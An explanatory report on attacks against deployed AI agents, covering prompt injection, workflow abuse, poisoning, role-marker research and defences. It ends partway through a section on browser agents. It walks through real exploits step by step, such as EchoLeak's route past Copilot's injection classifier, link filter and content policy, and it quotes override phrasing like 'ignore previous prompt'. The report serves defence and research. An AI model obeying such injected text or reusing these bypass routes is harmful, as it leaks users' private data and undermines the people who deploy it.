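# Prompt injection, workflow abuse and data-pipeline attacks on deployed AI systems

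## What are attacks on deployed AI systems, and how do the three kinds differ?

Attacks on deployed AI systems are attempts to turn an AI system already in use against its owner or users. Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A deployed system also includes the model's instructions, data sources, tools and permissions, and an attacker can target any of these parts.

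Most known attacks on deployed AI systems fall into three broad kinds, though real attacks often combine them. Prompt injection works through the text a model reads, workflow abuse through the automated actions a system carries out, and data-pipeline attacks through the data and software that go into the system.

### The parts of a system, and where an attacker can write

A company assistant might read employees' email, search internal files and send messages. When an employee asks it what a supplier wrote about an unpaid invoice, the application first assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives before producing its next output. The context window starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as a rule against sharing salary data. It then includes any notes the assistant stored in earlier sessions (its memory), followed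 by the employee's question.

The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it produces a tool call, a request for software to run an action. Here the action is a search for emails from the supplier. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, and the model produces its next output from the enlarged text. That output may be a second tool call to search the company's files. Looking up documents and adding them to the context window before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Finally, the model writes its answer or makes another tool call to send the supplier a message.

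This model is an agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. The process around it is an AI-driven workflow, a business or software process in which a model reads inputs and triggers actions. The workflow can run without an employee present. For example, the company could have the assistant go through every incoming invoice overnight. Many such systems reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

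An attacker can write into the assistant at five places:

- The user's input. An employee with bad intentions, or an intruder using an employee's account, types into the chat box.
- Outside content. Anyone who knows a company address can send an email that the assistant will later read, and anyone can publish a web page that it might open.
- Stored documents and memory. A file in a shared folder, or a false note in the assistant's memory, stays there until somebody removes it.
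- Training data. Whoever supplies examples to the model's developer, or publishes text that the developer later collects, has some influence on how the model behaves.
- Installed software. The assistant depends on packages, plug-ins, MCP servers and the model file itself, most of which the company did not write.

These places differ in who can reach them and in how long the attacker's text keeps working. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks partly by duration. Some take effect within one call to the model and some within one session. Others persist across sessions because the attacker has written to memory, and still others are in the training data or the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A hostile email may matter only when the assistant reads it, whereas a false note in memory can affect the answer to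 an unrelated question weeks later, when nobody has reason to connect the two.

### The three kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In the running example, the supplier's email might contain a paragraph telling the assistant to look for bank details and send them to an outside address. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

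In workflow abuse, an attacker exploits the steps a system is allowed to take. The company allows the assistant to search files and send messages. If the assistant searches for contracts and then sends them to a stranger, it uses only these two permissions, but the result is exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. According to Chu, a defining property of attacks on agents is that the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, so checking each action separately may find nothing wrong. An injected instruction usually sets off such a chain, but a forged invoice that contains no instruction to the model could also lead an overnight payment workflow to pay it.

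A data pipeline collects, processes and stores data and supplies it to a model, in training or in use. Data-pipeline attacks interfere with these steps or with the software that moves the data. In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, it has a backdoor. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions in what an assistant stores between sessions. Other attacks go through the software supply chain, which consists of the outside packages, plug-ins, services and model files that a system depends on.

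A single attack can combine all three kinds. Suppose an outsider emails the company a supplier handbook, and an employee saves it in the shared folder. A month later, a colleague asks the assistant about payment terms, and the retrieval step copies a passage from the handbook into the context window. The passage contains an instruction to the model, and the assistant follows it by sending a message that changes the account for future payments. The attacker has used a poisoned document store for delivery, a prompt injection to take control, and a payment workflow to do the damage. An analyst could file this incident under any of the three headings, so two analysts who choose differently will report different totals.

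### Direct injection and the first demonstrations

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the attack. This was the first form demonstrated in public. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples involving GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many early applications used. He told the model to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence contained an order to ignore that instruction and output a mocking phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

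A day later, the software developer Simon Willison gave the technique its lasting name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which compared it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a careless program builds database commands by joining its own text to a visitor's input, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to execute it. Developers building on GPT-3 were joining their own text to user input in the same way. Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection" a few months earlier, in May 2022, and a Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that same month.

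Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's data separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. Improvised fixes did badly from the start. Goodside proposed wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that appeared to get past it. Researchers now call an attack adaptive if someone designs or adjusts it against the particular defence under test.

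Within days, people were attacking real products. A recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work, and strangers got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work.

In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested attacks more systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, which makes the model print a string of the attacker's choosing, from prompt leaking, which makes it disclose the application's own instructions. They tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time when the string was "I hate humans" and 70% of the time when it was harmless. Their best prompt-leaking attack succeeded 23.6% of the time. The strongest model they tested was the easiest to hijack, while attacks on the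 smallest succeeded 13.8% of the time. These results cover one family of models from 2022, none of them an agent with tools, and are now only of historical interest.

Percentages like these are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A low rate can mislead. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one success, so the number of attempts it takes also matters. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% rate, an attacker who sends the company assistant 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and 300 emails raise that to about 95%. Real attempts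 are not independent, since a defender may notice early ones and block later ones.

### Indirect injection

In the early demonstrations, the attacker and the user were usually the same person, which limited who could be harmed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks placed in outside content that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need access to the system and can harm other people who are using it normally.

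They described several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can put it where a search is likely to find it, in a web page, a social media post or a public code repository, or email it to the target. A short instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and a model that accepts images can pick up instructions from a picture. They found that text on a web page affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it. They also attacked code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4.

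One of Greshake and colleagues' scenarios is very close to the company assistant. An assistant reads an email containing instructions and follows them, accessing personal data and sending email with no human involved. They presented this as a possibility, at a time when few assistants had such powers. Another scenario is a worm, in which an email assistant that reads a hostile message passes it on to other people's assistants.

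Some prompt injections are hard to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues included a case in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without knowing what it contains. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks, defines direct injection as coming through the user's input, whether or not the user intended it, so the pasted text would count as direct. For someone running a system, it seems more useful to ask who wrote the text, because that determines whether the user is the attacker or the victim.

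### Jailbreaks, and attacks that use AI

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own content rules, whether or not anyone is attacking an application. For example, an employee jailbreaks the company assistant by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon. An outsider whose email causes the assistant to forward a payroll file has carried out a prompt injection. This may not break any content rule, since forwarding files is part of the assistant's job.

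The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" have never had settled meanings. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, while the 2025 version made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his view, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

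The test is clear but of limited use, because nearly every chat product now joins the user's words to a system prompt. A better guide is whether the attacker is trying to override the application's instructions, which is prompt injection, or the safety rules that the model's developer trained into it, which is jailbreaking. According to OWASP, application developers can reduce injection through their system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continuing changes to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A jailbreak success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a hostile email can take over an assistant.

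Attacks on AI systems also differ from attacks that use AI as a tool. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is misusing the chatbot, but the victims are the people who receive the emails. Chu's survey excludes malware writing and automated phishing on the grounds that a separate literature covers them. Yet it cites an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign as confirmation that attackers are exploiting the weak points of agents, although those attackers used AI as their own tool and did not hijack someone else's assistant. Threat reports also mix the two categories, which makes their growth figures hard to interpret.

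### How the standard lists divide the attacks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, including two for AI. OWASP (2026) dates the current Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026, and OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to the vendor Respan, the first list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, and the second applies once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The company assistant falls under both lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

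The table groups entries from the two OWASP lists by the three kinds of attack, which OWASP does not do. The entry names come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

| Kind of attack | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
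| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection (1st) | Agent Goal Hijack (1st) |
| Workflow abuse | Excessive Agency (3rd); Improper Output Handling (10th) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (2nd); Identity and Privilege Abuse (3rd); Unexpected Code Execution (5th) |
| Data pipeline: outside software | Supply Chain (4th) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4th) |
| Data pipeline: training data, documents, memory | Data and Model Poisoning (5th); Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9th) | Memory and Context Poisoning (6th) |

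"Excessive agency" means a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Vectors and embeddings are numerical representations of text that many RAG systems use to find relevant documents. Several entries on the LLM list fit no row because OWASP ranks risks, not all of which are attacks. Misinformation, in seventh place, can arise from a model's own errors without an attacker, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, in second, might result from any kind of attack.

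The order of the LLM list rests mainly on a vote among practitioners, although OWASP also examined 7,714 incidents for this edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says fewer clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard against injection. That is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

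Two American reference works classify these attacks differently. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, so it would present the supplier handbook example as a sequence of techniques. NIST AI 100-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. OWASP says its 2026 LLM list expands its mappings to both bodies' frameworks.

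Chu objects to sorting attacks by type because it does not show a designer where to put a control. The survey instead divides an agent into seven layers, including memory, tool execution and the outside ecosystem of software, and assigns each attack to the layer it targets. Chu alone classified the 116 papers behind the survey, so the counts for each layer are rough. The running example supports the objection. "Prompt injection" describes both a hostile email and a hostile note in the assistant's memory, but a filter on incoming mail can't catch the note once it is in storage.

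## Why do language models follow instructions hidden in the data they read?

A language model follows an instruction hidden in an email for much the same reason that it follows its user's instructions. Both reach it as text in a single sequence, and training has taught it to carry out requests. Developers label each part of the sequence with its source, but nothing forces the model to take the labels into account, and it has learned to do so only unreliably.

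### From separate inputs to one sequence

In the running example, the application starts with three separate pieces of text: the system prompt, the employee's question about an unpaid invoice and the supplier's emails. At this stage the software can identify the source of each piece.

The application then joins the pieces, putting role markers around each one. These are special codes that label the text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The application splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer, the employee or the supplier wrote it. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model writes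 tool calls the same way.

Role markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recount in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might reply "What is 2+2?", because it was only continuing the text. Users got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue between named speakers, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced the names with special markers that the software inserts, and added more roles as they needed them. The roles are now also ranked. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions.

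Software controls where the markers go, but not what the model does with the text between them. An operating system blocks a program from opening a protected file without permission, but a standard language model has no similar check on which instructions it follows. If the supplier's email contains an instruction, the model processes it in the same calculation as the employee's question, and what the model learned in training determines whether that instruction changes the next tool call.

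The labels can also be wrong. Software can pass outside content to the model under a role that normally carries instructions, a problem *LivePI* (2026) raises for group chats. *LivePI*, a test of agents in realistic settings, treats this content as untrusted whatever its role. An attacker can also type a marker into software that doesn't screen its inputs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) counts forged markers among the most common injection techniques.

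Once the email is in the context window, it usually stays there. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional agent appends every tool result to its context, so the model processes the injected text again at each later step. In the paper's tests of an undefended agent on four-step tasks, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded about 61% of the time, compared with 15% for those in the second. Repeated exposure may not fully explain the difference, because an early injection also leaves the agent more steps in which to do what the attacker wants.

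### How much the markers count

Ye and colleagues studied how four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters represent the source of a text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every marker, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

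Next, they applied the probe to real messages from 200 conversations between users and chatbots. When they wrapped these messages in tool markers, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76–88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. These models internally represent text that reads like a user's message as coming from the user, largely regardless of its label.

The probe's ratings also predict whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues placed a fixed request to upload a private file in various web pages and surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated outright that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the request least like user text, and 70% when it rated the request most like user text. That is a correlation, but another of their experiments comes closer to showing a cause. They wrote attacks that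 imitated a model's own reasoning, and when they reworded them to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Position has a similar effect. Developers had already noticed that instructions towards the end of a long system prompt have less effect. In the probe's readings, later tokens registered less and less as system text, and inserting extra system markers did not change this.

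These findings may not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The method also assumes that a model represents each role as a direction in its activations. Still, the probe's readings predicted which attacks would work, so it was probably measuring something real.

### A formal definition

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure in an indirect injection as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, but has no right to redefine the user's task.

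Combining their account with Wen and colleagues' gives a compact definition. Let *G* be the user's goal, *X* the outside content that the agent reads, and *M* the part of *X* that the attacker controls. Let τ be the sequence of actions and results when *X* is harmless, and τ′ the sequence for the same goal when *M* contains an injected instruction. An indirect injection occurs when

Δ(τ, τ′) > 0,

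where Δ measures how far the two sequences diverge.

For the email assistant, *G* is to find out what the supplier wrote about the invoice. *X* is the set of emails that the search returns, and *M* is a paragraph in one of them telling the assistant to send bank details to an outside address. The two sequences might be:

- τ: search the mailbox, then answer the employee.
- τ′: search the mailbox, search the company's files for bank details, send them to the outside address, then answer the employee.

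Here the injection adds tool calls, which Wen and colleagues call control-flow manipulation. An injection can also keep the same tools and change only their inputs, which they call data-flow manipulation. If the employee had asked the assistant to email the supplier a purchase order, an attacker would only need to change the recipient's address.

The definition is too broad on its own. If the supplier's email says that a corrected invoice is in the next message, a good assistant will open that message, which it would not otherwise have done. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore makes authorisation the test. In an indirect injection, the change in the assistant's actions must come from an instruction in outside content that nobody with authority approved. If an employee tells the assistant to carry out the requests in a manager's email, the assistant is right to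 follow them.

A defender also needs to know whether the user's task got done. *PIPETTE* (2026), which tests agents' resistance to injection, checks the attacker's task and the user's task separately. In a jailbreak, the user's request is harmful, so the model only has to refuse. But if an assistant stops work at a suspicious email, it blocks the attack and the employee still doesn't know about the invoice in that email. To block the attack and finish the user's task, the assistant has to ignore the attacker's paragraph and use the rest of the email.

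### Why SQL injection had a fix

The comparison with SQL injection suggests that careful engineering should solve this problem. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's input, such as a request for the customer with a given name. The database works out the structure of the command without using the input, then treats the input only as a value. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

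*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places prompt injection in a line of similar failures, in which one channel carries both control and data. In the buffer overflows of the 1990s, an attacker's data overflowed into the part of memory that controlled the program. Engineers responded with input-length checks and non-executable memory. Parameterised queries dealt with SQL injection, but prompt injection is still unsolved. Natural language lacks the fixed grammar that separates commands from values in a query language, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

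In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent fix. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text telling the model to approve the application. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. On this view, training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which text is data, imposes a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as developers have mitigated SQL injection.

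The NCSC post instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider's benefit. Developers can usually correct such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The post recommends making attacks less likely, limiting the damage with ordinary software, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

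I find no reason to doubt this as a description of current models, but the buffer overflow complicates the forecast.

A computer's memory also holds code and data side by side, as bytes that look alike. Marking some regions as data worked because the processor enforces the marking every time. Sharing a channel therefore doesn't by itself make a system insecure, but a standard language model has no component that is guaranteed to enforce such a label.

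### Is the weakness structural?

OWASP's June 2026 report on agent security gives an explanation similar to the NCSC's. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the report describes the root cause as architectural, because there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made the same point at a conference that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

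"Architectural" could mean that nothing in a standard model enforces the boundary, which is plainly true. It could also mean that no amount of training will produce a reliable boundary, which needs an argument. Pant and colleagues, three independent researchers, argue for this second claim with a theorem.

Their argument starts from the task of telling trusted text from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

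*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect classifier would mislabel 5% of cases. Pant and colleagues then observe that untrusted text feeds into the calculations that decide on tool calls, as it must if the model is to use that text at all. Finally, an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, while training covers a finite number. They conclude that no defence working only inside the shared representation can guarantee that tool calls and refusals depend on what the outside text means and never on how the attacker encoded it.

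The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests, because it assumes that system prompts and user messages overlap in the model's later layers. Across three tokenisers, 62–82% of the tokens found in system prompts also appeared in user messages, but this shows overlap only at the input. Later layers combine each token with its neighbours, its position and the role markers, so the same word can end up with different representations. The researchers measured how far apart the two kinds of text were inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found the gap widest in an early layer and narrower towards the end. But their statistic doesn't establish how much the distributions overlap, and they compared system prompts with ordinary user messages, which differ in subject as well as source.

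The proof also has a gap. Even if training has not confirmed the right behaviour on an input, it doesn't follow that the model behaves wrongly there, since a model can behave correctly on inputs it has never seen. The property is an odd fit for prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every injected order, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy it. The proof supports only the more modest claim that good behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on every possible input. That is true of any learned skill, and a company can't use it to estimate how often its assistant will fail.

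The opposing view is that a model can learn the boundary between instructions and data. Markers in the sequence show where text came from, and training could teach a model to rely on them. Models have clearly learned something useful, since most of them almost never followed a standard injection in a web page in one of Ye and colleagues' tests.

Ye and colleagues reply that such models have mostly memorised what attacks look like. If the company assistant has learned to treat requests for bank details as suspicious, it may refuse the finance director's legitimate request and still follow an email that asks for something its training never covered. An assistant that recognised the email as outside content would avoid both problems. As evidence of memorisation, they cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark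 scores. Their own probe results also suggest memorisation, although the markers had some effect, so the models had learned roles to some extent. Training can probably make the boundary much stronger than it is now, but an attacker who can keep trying has to find only one way past it.

### How training and encoding try to create a boundary

The easiest approach, which needs no training, is to put outside text between delimiters and tell the model to treat it as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as useful practice but not a hard security boundary, because the warning is just more text in the model's input. The effect of any such label depends on how the model has learned to use it.

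Instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, teaches the model to use the ranking of roles. The training examples include conflicts, such as a tool result that contradicts the user's request, and the target answer follows the higher-ranked source. After enough examples, the model should do the same in new conflicts. But it may learn an easier rule that also fits the examples, such as following whatever comes first if the real instruction always came first in training. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on separate roles produced such positional shortcuts.

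SecAlign uses preference training, which works on pairs of answers. The model receives a legitimate instruction together with data that contains an injected one. One answer carries out the legitimate instruction, and the other obeys the injection. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. This gives the model an explicit example of what to avoid, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only shows it what to imitate. Wen and colleagues describe SecAlign and the related method StruQ as teaching a model to follow the instruction slot and ignore orders in the data slot. They also note that agents depend on models that follow instructions well, but that models have become more susceptible to injection as they have improved at this.

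Both kinds of training make the attacker's preferred output less likely for inputs similar to the training examples, but they don't make it impossible. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defined a formal measure of how well models that answer a single prompt separate instructions from data, and used it to test prompt wording, automatic prompt optimisation and fine-tuning. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarises such measurements and reports that current models maintain no usable separation and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably creates it. It concludes that enforcement has to happen outside the model, through designs that restrict what the model is permitted to do.

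Separate encodings change the model's input instead. In *ASIDE* (2025), a token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding, *E*. If the same token appears in data, the software multiplies the embedding by a fixed rotation, *R*, so the model receives *RE*. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, the data tokens keep their relations to one another while the whole set points in a different direction. The word "send" in the supplier's email now differs from "send" in the employee's question before the first layer processes either. The supplier can't undo this by choosing different words, because the software applies the rotation after the text arrives.

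Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation that would escape their theorem, but it doesn't seem to meet their condition, which requires a source label that survives every layer and that the model's internal processing can't alter. ASIDE applies its rotation only once, at the input. An attacker can't forge the resulting label, but later layers can still mix the two kinds of token. The model must also learn that rotated text carries no authority, so it can still disregard the label.

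All of these methods also depend on the application sorting text correctly, and a text's source alone doesn't determine what the assistant should do with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem. It points out that a fuller policy would require finding new instructions inside the data and then deciding whether the agent should follow them. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to work through the list of tasks in a colleague's email. The assistant has to follow that list, even though it arrived as data, and ignore an item that a stranger wrote lower down in the same forwarded thread.

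## How does an injected instruction turn into stolen data or unwanted actions?

An injected instruction does damage when the model turns it into a tool call and ordinary software runs that call with the user's permissions. In the running example, the supplier has no account at the company and can't open its files. The assistant can open every file the employee can, so the supplier only needs to influence which tool calls the assistant makes.

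### The confused deputy

This makes the assistant a confused deputy, the kind of program the NCSC's David C compared language models to. Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address. The assistant requests the file using the employee's account. The file server confirms that the account may read the file and supplies it. The mail server then confirms that the same account may send email. Both checks work as designed, but neither covers who came up with the request, and the tool call doesn't show whether the employee's words or the supplier's led to it.

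An attacker who can instruct an email assistant can also gain access to the user's other accounts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email that asks his assistant to forward his password-reset messages and then delete them from his inbox, and claims he has approved this. Whoever received those messages could take over accounts that the assistant itself can't open, and Willison would probably not notice that the messages had arrived.

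An assistant can also become a confused deputy without any injected text. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw that Manifold Security had found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge the click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. Developers can add a check for forged clicks that is more reliable than any existing check for forged requests in emails.

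### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The company assistant has all three, since it reads internal files, opens mail from strangers and sends messages. Theft by indirect injection needs all three, so removing any one prevents it, though other kinds of harm may still be possible.

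| Capability removed | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | It can send spam, buy goods or delete files |
| Untrusted content | The outsider can't get an instruction to the model | A dishonest user can still misuse it, and it can still make mistakes |
| A way out | The data stays inside the company | It can delete files, alter records or give the user false answers |

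Removing untrusted content gives the most protection, but an email assistant that can't read outside email isn't much use. Keeping the three capabilities in separate sessions isn't enough if the assistant has a memory, because an instruction from a web page could remain in memory until a session with access to private files.

The routes by which data can leave a system are also easy to overlook. Any tool that makes web requests can carry data to an attacker, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Vendors still tend to focus on blocking these routes. Willison lists 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025 in which researchers demonstrated data-theft attacks on commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data took. Closing a route doesn't stop the injection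 itself, so it doesn't prevent deleted files or unwanted purchases. Meta's later Rule of Two, a design rule for agents, also covers an agent's ability to change things. People who connect their own tools through MCP have no vendor to find and close these routes for them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack that could steal data from it with a single email, and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

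A similar attack from the previous year sent data out only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a phishing email that made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into that link, using characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

EchoLeak began with an email from an outside sender that contained only text, with no attachment or malware for an ordinary email filter to catch. Microsoft also had a classifier for injection attempts, and an email that openly ordered Copilot to ignore its instructions would have set it off. Aim's researchers instead wrote their email as a business request to the human recipient. It asked for confidential project information and cited compliance as a reason not to mention the email in the reply.

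The attacker's email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. The retrieval step then added the email to the context window along with internal material. The email contained instructions for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in that context and write them into a web address on the attacker's server. A server records the full address of each request it receives, so a single request to that address would deliver the data.

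Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers used its answer as the way out. This took them past three more obstacles:

- The link filter. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown, the formatting language that Copilot uses, also allows a writer to put the address on a separate line, and links in that form got through.
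- The click. A user would still have had to click the link. The researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays the answer.
- The list of permitted domains. Copilot's page had a content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load content from, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. A Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages was. The researchers addressed the image to that service and gave it the attacker's address to fetch, so the browser contacted Microsoft and Microsoft contacted the attacker.

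The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published the attack on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images, and links whose addresses are listed separately, from outside content. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak is known only as a researchers' demonstration on a real product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That seems too strong, since researchers had already demonstrated data theft from Bing Chat in June 2023.

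The official severity scores also leave it unclear how dangerous the flaw was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores rate how severe the flaw would be if someone exploited it.

The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail. The attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing what it found. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request could be missing from all of the employer's logs, whereas EchoLeak's final request started in the victim's browser, where a company might have been able to record it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and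 OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no evidence of victims.

Similar attacks on office and chat assistants were still working in August 2026. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a password, and Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa stole user data from xAI's Grok. Utevsky's web page contained encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them. When a user asked for a summary, Grok decrypted the instructions, which directed it to assemble a false "key" from the user's personal data and send it to the attacker's address. A filter that scans the page beforehand finds only encrypted text. Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared, about two months after the June warning.

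### A browser agent that messages every contact

A browser agent can do even more, because it works in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which normally prevents one website from interfering with another. But an agent reads one site and then acts on another, as its user would, so it can carry an attacker's instruction from the first site to the second.

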